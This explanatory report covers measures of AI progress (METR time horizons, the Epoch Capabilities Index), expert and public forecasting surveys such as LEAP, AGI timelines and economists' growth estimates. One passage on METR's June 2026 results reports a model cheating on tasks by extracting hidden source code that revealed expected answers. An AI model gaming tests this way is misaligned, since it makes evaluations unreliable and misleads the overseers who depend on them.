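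An error that affects only the newest models changes the slope of the trend as well as its level. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from one hour to 12 in just over 11 months, doubling every 97 days. The corrected figure for Opus 4.6 gives a doubling every 118 days. Extended to the end of 2028, the original trend reaches about 12 working years and the corrected one about two. Two points are too few for a forecast, but the comparison shows how much the result can depend on a few guessed task lengths.

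Doing better on easy tasks can also shorten a model's measured 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. The model's few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. Dropping the tasks that METR has made public reduced the 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few machine-learning problems among them. METR found no sign that the model had memorised those problems.

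By June 2026 another problem had made the measure almost unusable for one model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
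| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time. METR did not consider any of the three robust. It relied on other benchmark results and the longer trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The usual rule is sensible for someone who wants to know whether a model does the work, but it may understate ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have solved it honestly had there been no loophole.

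### From tidy tasks to real research

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can score most of them. Real jobs involve other people, unstated goals and results that someone has to judge. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it assessed their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. It has found similar exponential trends outside software, but with time horizons of very different lengths.

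The November update tested this gap directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of its exercises. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more open-ended exercises and was not surprised by the results.

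The people METR times are also new to each problem. Someone who already knows the code could finish much faster, up to ten times faster by some estimates. A task that METR counts as 40 hours might then take an afternoon for the engineer who normally does that work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) avoids some of these problems by estimating how often the company's coding agents complete its staff's real research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

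In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks these figures discredit the usual extrapolations. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, even after he raises the reported rates to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The 80% horizons that people infer from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the charts predict.

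The 50% horizon tells a less gloomy story. METR's type of curve, drawn through OpenAI's two success rates for each month (with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges), gives these rough results:

| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | About 50 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | About 2 hours 15 minutes | About 16 minutes |

Two points are too few to determine a curve, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the pattern fits Naam's finding. Agents became much better at long tasks they had usually failed, while the length of task a researcher could confidently hand over hardly changed. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, more slowly than on METR's chart but still fast. At that rate, it would reach about two working weeks by the end of 2028. That projection is as fragile as the ones from METR's data, but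 it implies a very different workplace from one where AI completes projects that take a person years.

Naam is right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents do unaided in a real laboratory. His argument about the rate of improvement is weaker, because OpenAI warns that its researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If they gave them harder work, as people tend to do with a capable assistant, the success rates would understate the progress.

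### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a second trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks and does not depend on timing how long people take to do tasks. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different but overlapping sets of tests. A model gets a higher score for doing well on tests that other strong models fail.

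On the index, 2026 looks like a continuation of an already fast trend for the industry as a whole, perhaps with a slight acceleration. The technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that Epoch estimates frontier growth at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025 from an internal version of the index. The difference is small, and some of it may come from the use of different versions of the index.

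These rates agree well with METR's. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 130 days, and 16.4 points means one every 111 days. Those figures are close to METR's 131 days since 2023 and the 3.6 months (about 110 days) in the November report. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the rule comes from models that METR had measured. Both measures also rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers.

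Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. Nobody has shown that one more point on a capability index always represents the same improvement in ability, the way one more degree Celsius always represents the same increase in temperature. A straight line on the ECI chart may therefore reflect how Epoch built the scale as much as how fast AI is improving. The objection applies to time horizons too, since going from one hour to two may be a much smaller achievement than going from one month to two, or a larger one.

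Anthropic's figures do show a break in the trend. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported on 5 November that its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only if Anthropic's unreleased models are counted. With public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

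Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's doubts about its own estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's rise came from catching up with its rivals, which would make its own line steeper than the industry's. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter. They will have a better test when Anthropic releases these models or their successors. If the acceleration is real and the company is now at the frontier, Epoch's public index should begin to rise noticeably faster than 14 points a year.

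## What experts, forecasters and the public expect

People have to judge whether a trend will continue and how much a given score will matter outside the test, because a trend line cannot settle either question. The most detailed attempt to collect such judgements is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. FRI, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, designed LEAP partly to check later who had been right.

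### The panel and its first forecasts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) looked for experts a policymaker would be likely to consult. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. FRI puts the same questions to about 1,400 members of the American public and to 60 superforecasters, most of whom finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

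The first three surveys contained 18 questions. Many ask for a quantity on a given date, such as the share of American electricity that AI will use in 2030. Panelists give a median, a value they think the result has a 25% chance of falling below, and a value they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. They also explain their reasoning, and FRI awards prizes for accuracy and good explanations.

The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. AI would use 7% of the country's electricity, and driverless cars would provide 20% of ride-hailing trips. White-collar employment would still grow by 2%, less than the 6.8% implied by the past trend. These effects would be large and visible, but far smaller than those the heads of AI companies were predicting for the same years.

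The medians conceal a good deal of disagreement. A quarter of the experts thought that AI-discovered medicines would bring in most of the sales revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, and another quarter put the share below 10%. Murphy and colleagues measured how much of the spread came from this kind of disagreement and how much from each person's own doubts. They fitted a probability curve to each expert's three values, pooled the curves, and split the variance of the result:

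total variance = average variance within each expert's curve + variance between the experts' mean forecasts

On the questions where the variance could be split, 49% came from experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. Finding out which expert was right would therefore remove only about half of the uncertainty. The split is approximate because it is hard to tell from three values how likely a person thinks extreme results are.

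The panel gives little support to the popular idea that AI companies' employees expect fast progress and economists expect slow progress. FRI made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups and found a statistically significant difference in 32, where chance alone would produce about 20. Superforecasters also mostly agreed with the experts, and where the two differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress.

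### Three scenarios for 2030

One question in the first survey attracted more attention than the rest because it asked about AI progress as a whole. FRI described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030:

| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews literature like a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Helps laboratories make quick improvements to existing technologies | Does years of research in days, weeks or months, with revolutionary results |
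| Software | Handles about half of the freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | Handles almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | Does at least as well as any human freelancer |
| Customer service | Resolves most complaints, alongside a human team | Could replace nearly the whole team | Does at least as well as any human agent |
| Writing | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
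| Organising work | Well-defined office tasks of up to an hour | Operational projects lasting several days | Managing a film studio as well as a very good chief executive |
| Driving | Better than in 2025, but not everywhere | Anywhere a person can drive | Also off-road, and far more safely than people |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do this in any American home as fast as most people | Do this in any home in the world, and repair the plumbing |

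The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if a system is about as reliable at it as a human professional and costs no more than that professional's time. FRI has used similar scenarios to ask economists about growth.

In the first published results, the average expert gave the rapid scenario 23% and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. Two criticisms in late 2025 showed that it is unsafe to read the 23% as the chance experts saw of AI that can match or surpass the best human minds by 2030, or the 28% as the chance they saw that AI would hardly improve, as many readers did.

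### The missing low option

The slow scenario describes more capable AI than its name suggests, as Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In it, AI can do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs as reliably as a professional and book a family holiday as well as a good travel agent. Such a system is a strong assistant with some of the independence of an AI agent. Bouchard went further and called it AGI or something close to it. Panelists who expected AI to stall at its 2025 level, or to end up as very effective chatbots, had no scenario that matched their view. The first version of the report made this harder to notice by describing the slow scenario as a plateau close to current levels.

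One of the report's authors replied in the comments, noting that the reply was not FRI's official position. The author said the question asked which scenario would match best, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario should still have chosen it. Adding scenarios would have covered more futures but made a long survey longer, and other LEAP questions did allow for very low progress. But the author agreed that FRI should have included the words "best matching" when it presented the results.

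That reply answers part of the objection. If panelists followed the instruction, the 28% includes a complete standstill as well as a capable assistant, so it overestimates the chance of the "very effective chatbots" outcome. But people who see three scenarios labelled slow, moderate and rapid may also assume that the middle one is the sensible forecast. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to FRI, doubted that this mattered much. He argued that respondents would have given the slow scenario more than 28% if they had thought it ambitious. Bouchard replied that people could dismiss the problem this way with almost any result, and that the only real test is to give different people different versions of the question. She is right about that, and FRI says it is testing the effect of wording within LEAP.

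People interpreted the slow scenario very differently. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the abilities it describes by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand, while some LEAP panelists thought AI had already reached them in 2025.

By late 2026 the slow scenario no longer described AI well, because AI was ahead of it in mathematics and perhaps behind it in software. AI had produced new mathematics, which is rare in the scenario. But OpenAI's agents still needed help with most of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks, which puts them below the scenario's standard for software if the two kinds of work are comparable. A panelist who has to choose one scenario in 2030 may also find that none fits well.

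### A share of votes or a probability

The other criticism concerns what the percentages measure. FRI asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was, but it reported the answers as probabilities. Bouchard compared this to an election forecast, where predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

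The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability p. If it happens, a share a of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, a share b will choose "rapid" anyway. LEAP scores this kind of answer by its squared error, so the best answer is the average of the two possible shares, weighted by their probabilities:

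best answer = p × a + (1 − p) × b

An expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and assumes shares of 90% and 20% like the error rates in one of titotal's examples, should answer 36%. By the same formula, an expert who makes those assumptions about the panel and answers 23% believes that rapid progress has only about a 4% chance, because 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.2 ≈ 0.23. The published average could therefore reflect a belief in rapid progress several times weaker than it appears.

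Few panelists are likely to have done this calculation. The question came with several pages of scenarios, and many people likely just gave their own probability instead. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted that he had misunderstood the question. FRI described it differently in the body of the report and in a footnote.

FRI corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended asking about the panel. He argued that nobody can check a private opinion about whether progress was rapid, but FRI can count the panel's votes in 2030 and reward accurate predictions. He also thought that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, which rest on many other questions. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stands, but would have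 asked for a plain probability first and then added a question that FRI could score.

This design seems better. The current figures of 23% and 28% show that experts as a group did not consider either end of the range negligible, but they don't support a more precise conclusion.

### How much AI will matter by 2040

Another LEAP question is more useful for judging whether AI could stay a modest technology, because it includes low-impact outcomes and concerns AI's effects instead of its abilities. It uses the writer Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies by impact, roughly as the Richter scale ranks earthquakes. A leading brand of windscreen wipers is at level 5, the video recorder at 6, credit cards and social media at 7, electricity and the car at 8, agriculture and the Industrial Revolution at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. Panelists estimated how likely AI's net impact was to fall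 at each of these levels by the end of 2040.

In the summer of 2025, the average expert gave level 8 or higher a 63% chance and level 6 or lower a 15% chance. FRI repeated the question in April and May 2026 and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Experts now gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, leaving about 30% for all levels below 8. Superforecasters gave those lower levels about 34%.

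So informed people still saw roughly a three-in-ten chance that AI would matter no more than credit cards or social media by 2040. Some of those outcomes are arguably not modest, since social media greatly changed daily life and politics. If only level 6 and below count as modest, the chance was about half as large even in 2025.

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered FRI's question both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Few changed their minds completely, and 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Nobody will score this question, because FRI has no objective way to decide which level AI has reached, so panelists had less reason to be careful than they did with questions about electricity or driverless cars.

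### Dates for AGI

The same survey in 2026 asked when AGI would arrive. FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does better than a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panelists had to predict when more than half of them would agree that such a system exists.

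The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance of AGI on this definition does not pass 50% until the late 2050s. The definition is also strict. A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants would not meet it if it could not do the same in some small profession, even though it would already have transformed the economy.

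Other surveys give very different dates, and the answers can depend heavily on how the question is worded. For the best-known survey, in 2023, the research group AI Impacts polled 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals. It was the largest such survey at the time, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. When the group asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median date was 2047. When it asked about machines that could take over every occupation, the median was 2116.

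The 69-year gap is hard to justify, because an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. It surprised even the researchers who ran the survey. Perhaps respondents took "task" to mean something small and well defined, but on reading "occupation" thought of a surgeon or a teacher, with all the unwritten responsibilities of the job. Most people quote only the earlier date. A later analysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines*, recommends combining the answers to both questions and showing the range of individual opinion.

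Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which 421 people, mostly readers of a newsletter about AI, forecast the coming year. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts had given a date 17 years later for almost the same event. AI progress between the two surveys may explain some of the gap, but people who follow an AI newsletter and volunteer for a forecasting exercise are also likely to expect more from AI than most researchers do.

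Anyone can make a forecast on the site Metaculus and change it at any time. *Situational Awareness*, a forum post that scores the predictions of the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, reports that in February 2026 the site's forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Its table comes with a warning that it mixes definitions. In July 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions showed forecast dates of October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a weaker version.

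| Forecasters | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| 421 respondents to the survey of 2025 forecasts | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2030 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2047 |
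| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2116 |

Governments need different ones of these dates for different decisions. A labour ministry might care about the year in which AI can do most office work at a reasonable cost, which could come long before the last occupation is automated.

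Careful definitions do not always ensure that forecasters interpret a question the same way. FRI and METR carefully defined the threefold speed-up in their pilot study, but METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports signs that some participants still understood it differently. FRI had to drop a LEAP question about AI in schools from its analysis because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. The format of an answer can also affect forecasts. In an earlier FRI survey on human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of events such as a lightning strike. LEAP's defenders note that very small probabilities are a special case, and forecasts of AGI are probably less sensitive to format.

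80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of forecasters and finds that all of them moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier in recent years. It also concludes that none of them seems especially reliable.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The longest test of expert forecasts on AI comes from a tournament that FRI held in 2022 with 169 specialists and superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. The clearest failure was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best secondary-school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%. On three other AI tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts, specialists had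 put the chance of AI reaching the scores it did at between 21% and 44%, and superforecasters at between 7% and 20%.

LEAP's experts have made similar mistakes. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, as FRI reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that this version of the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them. The jump was therefore smaller than it looks in percentages, but the experts' forecast for 2030 was still badly wrong.

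Two other LEAP forecasts look too low. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by the end of 2030, but by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored above 75% on the harder fourth tier. In spring 2026, experts expected the 80% time horizon on METR's measure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

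Forecasts for 2025 by the newsletter readers were much better. Epoch AI gives the following results:

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
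| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern about technology. They greatly underestimated revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure was several months old. Epoch AI calculates that revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Even from that figure, the two- to threefold annual growth that many forecasters had in mind would have produced at most $19 billion.

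The 2022 tournament also included forecasts about climate technology that were much too optimistic. Specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. Experts therefore do not underestimate every new technology. They may find it harder to forecast a technology that improves through software and money than one that needs new industrial plants, though two examples cannot establish that.

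Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. FRI cautions that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favors such rules. Still, anyone who expects AI progress to depart from its recent trend within a year or two should have a specific reason.

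The people with the best short-term forecasting records disagree about the long term. In the tournament, accuracy on the early questions was unrelated to people's views about the dangers of AI or other threats by 2100. Among the newsletter readers, those who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. The two groups can agree about next year's test scores while disagreeing about what the scores mean. The underestimates are a good reason to give more probability to faster progress on tests, but they don't show whether AGI is more likely by 2030 or 2050.

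### What the public expects

LEAP's public sample expects less capable AI, and less change from it, than the experts do. Murphy and colleagues found that the median member of the public expected AI to assist with 10% of working hours in 2030, against 18% for the median expert, and to score 50% on FrontierMath, against 75%. The public expected driverless cars to provide 12% of ride-hailing trips, and the experts expected 20%. The public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of all the comparisons and more in 21%.

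The difference is larger for abilities that are further off. In the 2026 survey, the public's median date for an AI system that succeeds 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

The public also thinks a modest outcome is more likely than experts do. In 2025 the public gave a 57% chance that AI would matter less than electricity or the car by 2040, compared with 37% among experts. When FRI asked again nine months later, in 2026, the public's average on the impact scale had hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The new models released in between had changed experts' views more.

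Careless answers do not seem to explain the gap. FRI knew how accurate some members of the public had been in earlier studies, and the accurate ones did not consistently expect more or less progress than the others. The sample is unusual, though, because it consists largely of people who had taken an active part in earlier research, although FRI weighted their answers to match the American population. Participants also read background information and past figures before answering. People asked a similar question in a short telephone poll, with no time to think, may answer quite differently.

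Whether people welcome AI is a separate question from how much change they expect from it. Among the public, 42% expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and almost 70% of superforecasters. The public was much less hopeful than the experts that AI would help people solve problems or make difficult decisions, but about two-thirds of both groups thought that people would become worse at forming personal relationships. Someone can hold that view and still expect AI to be no more important than social media.

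## What economists expect AI to add to growth

Estimates of how much AI will add to annual economic growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point to more than ten points. Economists usually measure growth with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. One source of GDP growth is total factor productivity (TFP), how much output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

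### Acemoglu's case for a small effect

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, made the clearest case for a modest effect in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, treats the economy as a collection of tasks, such as drafting a contract or checking an invoice. As long as AI works by making individual tasks cheaper, a version of a result called Hulten's theorem gives its effect on the whole economy:

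gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

If tasks that make up 5% of the economy become 10% cheaper, total costs fall by 0.5%, which frees money and labour for other uses.

Acemoglu took his inputs from earlier research, which MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* summarises. Researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania estimated in 2023 that AI could affect about 20% of American job tasks. A 2024 study of computer vision (software that interprets images) found that firms could profitably automate only about 23% of the suitable tasks within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of tasks. Other research put the saving at about 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the saving is about 14.4% of total costs.

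0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

TFP would therefore be about 0.66% higher after ten years, a gain of less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowers the ten-year estimate to about 0.5% because he expects AI to help less with hard tasks than with the easy ones researchers have tested. He calls this gain disappointing, though better than zero.

Other economists dispute the share of tasks that firms can profitably automate. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reached 0.5 to 1.3 points a year with different assumptions about that share and about adoption. If firms could profitably use AI on all of the 20%, Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of 2.9% over the decade. If the cost saving also doubled, the gain would be 5.8%, or nearly 0.6 points a year, which is near the bottom of Aghion and Bunel's range.

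*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a broader objection, mainly that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels, above all research. If AI let more fields advance by using large amounts of computation, productivity growth might double, which would matter far more than cheaper paperwork.

The inputs also reflect the AI of their time. The 20% comes from judgements about language models in 2023, and the 23% from a different kind of AI. Neither study could measure agents that work alone for hours. Acemoglu's result is a reasonable estimate of what the systems of 2023 would add if firms adopted them slowly, but it is of little use for predicting growth if the systems keep improving.

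### A survey of five groups

Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast AI's abilities and the American economy together. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The results below group the company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts".

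Participants first gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, using scenarios much like LEAP's. They then forecast economic measures for 2030 and 2050, first overall and then assuming each scenario. For the main measures, they also gave low and high values for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario. The researchers checked the answers for contradictions and invited participants to fix any they found.

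Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted finished the survey. Only two of the economists who responded came from the study's pool of well-known names, and 37% had published in one of the five leading economics journals. Respondents were also younger and more often European than the invited economists overall. Reweighting the answers by experience and region changed the main results little.

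| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

These are averages, and individual economists differed widely. A quarter gave slow progress a less than 17% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. As in LEAP, anyone who expected AI to stop improving had to count that as "slow" progress.

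The next table gives the median economist's forecasts. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in early 2025.

| Assumption about AI | GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | GDP growth a year, 2045–2049 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (overall forecast) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| Slow progress | 2.0% | 2.0% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
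| Moderate progress | 2.6% | 2.8% | 60.7% | 57.0% |
| Rapid progress | 3.3% | 3.5% | About 59% | 55.0% |

The economists' overall forecast of 2.5% growth is close to the 2.4% average of the previous five years, but higher than most official forecasts. Karger and colleagues compared it with nine forecasts from government agencies, international bodies and private firms. Eight of them are between 1.9% and 2.1%, and only the White House budget office's, at 2.8%, is higher than the economists'. For the late 2040s, the two available forecasts are 1.3% and 1.6%. If AI progress is slow, the economists expect 2.0% growth, about the same as most official forecasts to 2029, so the extra half point in their overall forecast seems to come from the chance that AI progresses faster.

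The economists also expect faster productivity growth than Acemoglu does. They forecast TFP growth of 1.2% a year by 2030, up from about 1%. If AI accounts for the whole increase, its contribution would be roughly three times what he estimates.

The economists' forecasts for work differ more from official ones. The Congressional Budget Office expects labour force participation of about 62% in 2050, and the median economist expects 58.3%. Karger and colleagues calculate that rapid AI progress would eliminate around ten million jobs by then. They multiply the gap between the slow and rapid forecasts, 4.2 percentage points, by an adult population of 270 million, which gives 11 million before rounding. Strictly, these are people who have left the labour force for any reason. The economists expect unemployment of only 6% in the rapid scenario because people who stop looking for work do not count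 as unemployed.

If AI progresses rapidly, economists also expect workers' share of income to fall from about 55% to 45% by 2050, while median household income rises from about $81,000 to $100,000 after inflation. Most households would be better off, but owners of capital would gain more.

The economists are least sure about the rapid scenario. Their median range for growth in the late 2040s runs from 1% to 7%, with a 10% chance of growth below that range and a 10% chance of growth above it. AI experts' median forecast is higher, at 5.3%, and they see a 10% chance of growth above 9.3%. No group's median is close to the 30% annual growth that some writers on advanced AI have considered possible.

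### Whether they disagree about AI or about economics

Two economists may forecast different growth because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Tom Cunningham, an economist, argued in 2025 that the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues tested this by pooling the forecasts and splitting their variance:

V(Y) = E[V(Y | s, i)] + E[V(E[Y | s, i] | s)] + V(E[Y | s])

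V is the variance, E an average, Y the economic result, s the AI scenario and i the forecaster. The first term measures how unsure each person is about the economy when the scenario is given. The second measures how far people disagree about the economy in the same scenario. The third comes from the scenarios themselves, and it splits again into each person's doubt about which one will happen and disagreement between people about the probabilities. For economists, the results are:

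| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2025–2029 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the economy | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about the AI scenario | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the AI scenario | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Excluding each economist's own uncertainty, beliefs about AI itself account for only about 2% of the disagreement over growth to 2029, and beliefs about its effects account for 98%. The share due to beliefs about AI itself stays below 5% for every group and measure analysed.

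The method could have produced the opposite result. Karger and colleagues illustrate it with two imaginary forecasters. One sees a 40% chance of rapid progress and expects 8% growth if it happens, while the other sees a 10% chance and expects 6%. Without rapid progress, both expect growth of 2% or slightly more. In this example, most of the disagreement is about AI.

The real economists differ because they do not think it matters very much which scenario occurs. Their growth forecast for rapid progress is only about one percentage point higher than for the other scenarios. The middle half of the economists put the probability of rapid progress between 7% and 20%, and moving from the bottom of that range to the top should add only about 0.13 percentage points to the overall forecast. But the middle half of their forecasts for growth under rapid progress runs from 2.9% to 4.5%.

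LEAP's members answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median economist among them gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the figure in the main survey, but still forecast 2.5% growth.
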